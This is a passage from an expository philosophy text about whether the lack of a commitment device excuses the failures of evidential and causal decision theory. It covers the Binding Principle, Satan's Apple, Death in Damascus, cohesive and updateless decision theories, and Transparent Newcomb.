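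Weatherson makes the stronger claim that the players in his game have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails. Both believe that they would have announced Up on heads and that Demon foresaw this. But a reflective follower of EDT expects Demon to have predicted Down on tails, while a reflective follower of Gallow's theory expects it to have predicted Up. As in Newcomb's problem, they still agree on how likely each prediction is given each announcement. That is enough to answer Ahmed's objection about later choices, since neither player has a later choice to make.

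In December 2025, PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed no works citing Weatherson's paper. An evidential theorist might still respond that she won the only choice in dispute, by 44 to 34. She could add that on heads she made the same announcement as her rival, and Demon's prediction had already put the 400 out of her reach. Causal theorists use this same opportunity defence about the million, so she can't rely on it while rejecting theirs. A causal theorist such as Wells could accept the defence in both games, and would say that neither game is fair because a predictor favours one side.

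## Whether the lack of a commitment device excuses a theory

Followers of EDT could have avoided their losses in the last three cases if they could have committed in time. They would have committed to taking the box for free in Newcomb Coin Toss, to keeping the dollar in the Torture case, and to announcing "Up" on both heads and tails in Weatherson's signalling game. A defender of EDT may therefore blame the lack of a commitment device instead of the theory. A causal theorist can make the same excuse for a hitchhiker who dies in the desert because she wouldn't pay the driver later.

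In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use this excuse to defend ordinary decision theory against puzzles about infinitely many choices. Meacham turns their position into a general rule, the Binding Principle, and they have confirmed that it is what they meant. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Binding here means having extra options that settle later choices, not having a stronger will.

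The principle needs a restriction, because a theory might recommend maximising expected utility to people who can bind themselves and minimising it to people who can't. Lacking a commitment device wouldn't excuse the second recommendation, so Meacham suggests limiting the principle to theories whose recommendations depend only on an agent's credences, utilities and options.

### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the next is a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, halving the wait after each offer, so that he gets through all of them in two minutes. In Meacham's version, each piece is worth as much to Eve as its share of the apple. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Her possible results include:

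Take nothing: 0

Take the first n pieces and stop: 1 − 1/2ⁿ

Take every piece: 1 − 10 = −9

Suppose that Eve follows CDT or EDT and thinks her choice about one piece neither affects nor indicates her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, refusing the first won't prevent her expulsion. If she is going to take only finitely many, accepting the first won't get her expelled. Either way, the first piece adds half a unit, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, as she could have foreseen.

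It doesn't help to resolve to stop after a million pieces, because when the next piece arrives she will again do better to take it. If she can bind herself, however, she can settle on the first ten pieces and be sure of 0.999. (No plan is best, since one more piece always adds a little. Meacham therefore lets the theories accept any plan that comes close enough to the upper limit.)

The commitment device has to be perfect because, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues, even a tiny chance of it failing on each piece would ruin Eve. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

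Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve makes no mistake. They imagine her with infinitely many advisors, who sit in separate cubicles, care only about her interests, and each advise her on one piece. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37, and the others should do the same for their pieces. If she follows all this advice, Eve has to leave the Garden, though nobody has advised her badly. They conclude that agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject the idea that a series of choices could be irrational when each choice in it is rational, because people only ever face individual choices.

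An advisor who followed EDT might refuse his piece if he thought the others were like him, because his refusal would be evidence that they were refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues mention this reasoning but reject it, since they are causal theorists. So EDT shares CDT's trouble here only because Meacham stipulates that Eve's choices are no evidence about one another.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* makes Eve's position look worse. It compares her to someone with intransitive preferences, who might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Philosophers usually regard such preferences as plainly irrational, because a trader can drain the person's money through a series of swaps she accepts. Agents in Eve's position can be exploited in the same way, although nothing is obviously wrong with what they want.

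Greene thinks Eve comes to ruin because the case is built so that every piece is worth taking, not because she is unable to bind herself. On this view, people who judge rationality one act at a time should accept that rational agents can end in disaster. Greene suspects that Arntzenius and colleagues look for something else to blame because they feel that the disaster does reflect badly on the theory. This seems fair, since there would be no need to excuse the theory if Eve's choices really were all rational.

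### What the principle would excuse

Causal theorists often answer the wealth argument by saying that followers of EDT sometimes do badly too, as in Transparent Newcomb and the Yankees case. Meacham shows that the Binding Principle removes both replies. If binding is free, a follower of EDT commits herself to taking one box before she looks, and to betting on the Yankees before the predictor speaks. She then does as well as anyone, so her losses without a device don't count against her theory. But if the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, a follower of CDT still takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000, however many devices she has. The principle therefore excuses EDT's losses but not CDT's, which is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues.

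The same principle would excuse EDT's losses in Newcomb Coin Toss and the two cases from 2024, so it would remove nearly all the evidence critics have gathered against EDT's record.

The principle would also help CDT more than the before-birth case suggests. If a follower of CDT could have bound herself for free before the predictor examined her, she would have averaged $900,000, the same as a follower of EDT, so her loss in that version of Newcomb's problem would also be excusable. Under the principle, EDT's advantage comes only from cases where the forecast was made too early for the agent to influence it.

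Greene denies that those forecasts test decision theories at all. If the predictor finishes before an agent exists, no theory she adopts can change its prediction, so Greene thinks comparing winnings measures the process that produces agents rather than the theories they follow. An evidential theorist may answer that this assumes winnings count only when the theory *causes* them. Without that assumption, it still matters that people who take one box end up much richer than people who take two.

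### Would a theory recommend itself?

Meacham next considers a question that Skyrms raised in 1982. If an agent could use her present decision theory to choose which theory to follow in future, would she choose to keep it?

Nobody should expect it to do so in every situation. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but who expects to forget this, has good reason to want a rule that always bets on heads. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their credences correctly, keep the same values and follow their theory throughout. EDT and CDT both fail even then:

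- Before looking in Transparent Newcomb, with a 90% reliable predictor, a follower of EDT values following EDT at $101,000 and always taking one box at $900,000.
- Before the first piece of apple, Eve values following CDT at −9 and taking exactly 100 pieces at almost 1.

When binding is free, both failures disappear, because the agent can commit herself to the better plan and her theory tells her to do so. She then gains nothing by switching to another theory. Under the Binding Principle, neither failure would count.

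Wells regards EDT's failure as the more serious. In cases like Satan's Apple, the agent makes infinitely many choices, and that may explain the failure. But EDT also fails to recommend itself in Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss, where there are only two choices and the agent keeps her memory and values. However, CDT also fails to recommend itself in a finite case. A follower of CDT who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction would rather become a one-boxer, and she has only one choice ahead of her.

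### Dithering between two cities

In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, CDT gives no stable advice. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where it expects to meet him, and its forecasts are very reliable. If the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that he would be safer in Damascus. If he then switches to Damascus, he has the same kind of reason to switch back to Aleppo.

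Meacham isn't much troubled by this, since the man will still end up in one city or the other. Reed Richter's version is worse. In it, the man is in the desert, halfway between the cities and an hour's walk from each. He is tired, hungry and thirsty. Night will fall in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He goes back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city.

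A reader might object that the man can foresee all this turning, so a few steps towards Aleppo shouldn't make him think he will end up there. Meacham answers this by adding a chance that each step will carry the man further in some random direction. A step towards Aleppo then makes it more likely that he will end up there.

If the man could bind himself, he would pick a city and spend those four hours in a tavern. So the Binding Principle excuses CDT here, as it excused EDT in the wealth argument. A follower of EDT doesn't need the excuse, because the two cities are equally bad news. He can go to either, and once he has set off he has no reason to turn back.

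### More options make a different problem

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because the agent's options are part of the decision problem. If Eve has a commitment device, she faces a different problem from the one in which CDT led her to disaster. Even if she would have been all right with the device, CDT's advice is no better in the problem she actually faces.

He supports this with an older dispute about randomising devices. Some defenders of CDT said that its instability in Death in Damascus goes away if the man can let a coin decide. If Death can't foresee how the coin will land, the man has a 50% chance of surviving, compared with almost none without it. One could turn this into another excuse by saying that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for people without such a coin.

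Few people would accept that. Real people often have no suitable coin, and they still want to know what to do. The coin also changes the story a lot, because it gives the man something that an otherwise brilliant predictor can't foresee. Meacham adds that omniscience would be useful too, but that we still can't ignore a theory's bad advice to people who lack it.

A defender of the Binding Principle could reply that ignorance is often an excuse. If someone loses a sensible bet, we blame her luck or her lack of information, not her theory. But the excuse works only because the bet was sensible given what she knew. A sailor without a radio isn't to blame for missing a storm warning, but he is to blame for steering onto rocks he can see, even if somebody on the radio would have told him to turn. Likewise, the lack of a commitment device excuses Eve only if taking every piece was right without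 one. The principle can't establish that, and if something else did, the principle would be unnecessary.

Supplying the tool doesn't always help, either. Greene discusses a variant by Ahmed in which the man can pay $1 to let an unpredictable coin choose his city. Half the people who buy the coin survive, and nearly everyone else dies. Yet CDT seems to tell him to keep his dollar. Let d be his credence that Death is in Damascus. Then his chances of surviving, as CDT counts them, are:

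Go to Aleppo: d

Go to Damascus: 1 − d

Pay for the coin: ½

One of the cities always gives him at least a ½ chance of surviving, so it is never worth paying a dollar for the coin. If he turns the coin down and dies, nobody can blame his death on the lack of one.

Greene offers causal theorists a reply based on James Joyce's view that the man's deliberation will end in a tie, which he then needs some way to break. If his own way of breaking ties is predictable, Death has probably foreseen the result, so the man should pay for the coin. On this reply, the dollar buys a better tie-breaker, and the man is no longer comparing the coin with simply going to Aleppo.

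### The weaker principle

Meacham accepts a more modest rule, which Wells calls the Weak Binding Principle. A bad result doesn't count against any particular theory if *no* theory could have avoided it without binding. This seems right, since it would be unfair to blame one theory for something that all of them share. But it excuses far less than the original principle:

| Bad result | Would free binding prevent it? | Does another theory avoid it without binding? |
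|---|---|---|
| Followers of EDT fall behind in Newcomb Coin Toss | Yes | Yes, CDT |
| Followers of EDT usually miss the million in Transparent Newcomb | Yes | Yes, FDT |
| Followers of CDT usually miss the million after a forecast made before their birth | No | Yes, EDT |
| A follower of CDT dithers in the desert | Yes | Yes, EDT |
| Eve loses the Garden | Yes | Yes, a theory that lets her stop as planned |

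The Binding Principle excuses every result in the table except the one about a forecast made before birth, while the weaker principle excuses none of them.

Wells uses the weaker principle to defend Newcomb Coin Toss as an argument against EDT. He imagines a version in which each player writes both of her choices on a card, hands it to a proxy, and watches from a soundproof glass cell while the proxy carries them out. A follower of EDT can then write "look at the light, then take the box for free", and she does as well as a follower of CDT. Wells grants this but says it is a different game. Without the proxy she still does worse, and CDT is an example of a theory that avoids this result without a commitment device.

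Wells also argues that a lack both players share can't explain why one of them does worse. But an evidential theorist can say the same about Newcomb's problem. Suppose that both players know about the game before the prediction, and neither has a commitment device. The follower of EDT averages $900,000 and the follower of CDT $101,000, so by Wells's reasoning the follower of CDT can't blame her lower winnings on the missing device. She would have to complain instead that the predictor favours one-boxers.

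A separate difficulty for the weaker principle is deciding which theories count. Wells introduces it by imagining that every theory *under evaluation* has the same bad result. If only EDT and CDT are being evaluated, the principle excuses both in Transparent Newcomb, because their followers both average $101,000. If FDT is evaluated too, the principle excuses neither. Meacham's wording is stricter because it counts any decision rule at all. It is then hard to think of a foolish choice that the principle would excuse, since someone can always write a rule that forbids it.

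The principle may be most useful for results that don't depend on anyone's choice. In Death in Damascus, almost everybody without a coin dies, whichever theory they follow. The matching principle for randomising devices excuses CDT for the man's death, but not for its unstable advice, which EDT avoids.

### Acting as if one had committed

Meacham's case against standard decision theory requires rules that work without a commitment device. Several philosophers have proposed such rules. Under these rules, an agent should do what she would earlier have wanted to commit herself to doing. The rules differ mainly in how they define "earlier".

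Under David Gauthier's 1986 rule, as Greene restates it, people should carry out a plan if following it had the highest expected utility at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if plans are judged before the prediction, but CDT favours a plan to take both if they are judged afterwards. The rule doesn't specify which of these times to use.

Edward McClennen answers that the right time is when the agent actually made a resolution. According to CDT, she should still drop the plan when the moment comes, but under McClennen's *resolute choice* her earlier resolution gives her a reason to carry it out. A hitchhiker who resolves in the desert to pay therefore pays once she reaches the city. But as Greene objects, people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the prediction only when they are standing in front of the boxes. They have had no chance to resolve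 anything, so under resolute choice they should take both.

Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* doesn't require an actual resolution. It asks which complete plan, covering every decision problem she might meet, would look best from the agent's initial point of view. Let S be such a plan and P₀ her initial credences. In the evidential version:

Value of plan S = Σ P₀(K | S) × V(S and K)

She takes the plan with the highest value and does what it prescribes for her current problem. What she has learned can affect which act the plan prescribes, but not which plan she follows. In Newcomb Coin Toss, the best plan is to look at the light and take the box for free, so she earns $1,000 on average without paying anyone. In Satan's Apple, the theory permits but doesn't require her to stop after some finite number of pieces.

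An obvious objection is that people should act on what they believe now, not what they used to believe. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "should" already means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. That reply is reasonable, but using initial credences raises other problems. If they are the first credences the agent had, someone born certain that the box is empty will still take both boxes. It also seems arbitrary to give her first beliefs so much weight. Meacham prefers to use the credences she ought to have with no evidence, in which case even this agent takes one box.

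Greene finds a problem with each version of the theory. The evidential version tells people to give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking does no harm. The causal version needs to know whether the prediction has already happened, and someone stripped of all her evidence has no idea what the date is. Let t be her credence that she is located before the prediction. With a 90% reliable predictor, a plan to take one box is worth $799,000 more than a plan to take both if she is, and $1,000 less if she isn't. So the causal version favours one-boxing only if:

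t × $799,000 > (1 − t) × $1,000

This holds when t is above 1 in 800. That threshold is low, but it is strange that the advice depends on the probability a person with no evidence would assign to the year being early.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question of timing. A follower of FDT treats an accurate forecast as depending on her present choice, so she doesn't have to consider an earlier moment, and she doesn't need a contract, self-blinding or advance warning. They consider commitment devices inelegant and expensive by comparison.

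MacDermott and colleagues separate two parts of this proposal. To act as she would have committed herself to act, an agent must choose a whole rule for responding to what she might see, and she must evaluate that rule without using what she has in fact seen. They call such theories "updateless", and note that one can make an updateless version of CDT or EDT as well:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
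|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent doesn't need FDT's new kind of dependence to leave the $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb, because an agent who follows updateless CDT also leaves it, as long as her decision rule is a cause of the prediction. FDT's notion of dependence makes a difference when the agent plays against a copy of herself, but it is the least developed part of the theory. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out which things depend on her procedure in this sense. They think updateless EDT, which needs only ordinary correlations, is probably an adequate substitute.

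### With the million in plain view

All these rules can lead an agent to make a choice that looks wrong once she knows the facts. In Transparent Newcomb, for example, a follower of FDT sees the million and still leaves the $1,000. In Meacham's form of the problem, his evidential version tells an agent to leave the $1,000 even if she sees that the other box is empty, and he lists this among the theory's counterintuitive results. In Yudkowsky and Soares's form, the predictor predicts only what she would do on seeing the million, so a follower of FDT who finds the box empty can take the $1,000.

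Yudkowsky and Soares argue for leaving the money on the grounds that followers of CDT and EDT would commit themselves to doing so if they had the chance. If it is rational to commit to something, they say, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. A causal theorist can deny this, because signing a contract helps the hitchhiker to get rescued and paying in the city doesn't. A follower of FDT will answer that the driver's trust depended on what the hitchhiker would do in the city. That may be so, but then the argument relies on FDT's account of dependence and can't be used to support it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their argument gets its force from another one, which is that FDT's followers end up with more.

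The size of that advantage is easy to work out. Suppose that 1,000 followers of FDT and 1,000 followers of CDT play Yudkowsky and Soares's version with a 90% reliable predictor:

| | Full box | Empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of FDT | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $1,000 each | $900,100 |
| Followers of CDT | 100 people, $1,001,000 each | 900 people, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

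Leaving the $1,000 behind costs followers of FDT an average of $900 each, but they gain an average of $800,000 each by finding full boxes more often. Both figures are correct, and the dispute is over whether the choice deserves credit for the $800,000. A causal theorist says that each of the 900 people already had her million and threw away $1,000. A defender of FDT says that people who would have taken the $1,000 are rarely in that position.

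Gauthier later proposed a compromise. According to Greene, his revised rule is that people should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made it. The hitchhiker should pay, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being dead. Similarly, someone who sees the million should leave the $1,000, but someone who sees an empty box should take the $1,000. People who follow this rule lose the advantages of plans that would leave them worse off if carried out, such as threats. Someone who has threatened to hurt herself along with her opponent won't go through with it if the threat fails, and a good predictor will know that.

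These theories show that people can get the money without a device, so EDT and CDT can't be excused on the grounds that nobody could have done better. But people sometimes still need a device. In the case of the alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar, the best plan is to go there and not drink. Meacham admits that, according to cohesive decision theory, she should therefore go, even if she thinks she will probably give in once there. This would be good advice if a device kept her from drinking, but without one she would do better to follow EDT or CDT and stay at home.
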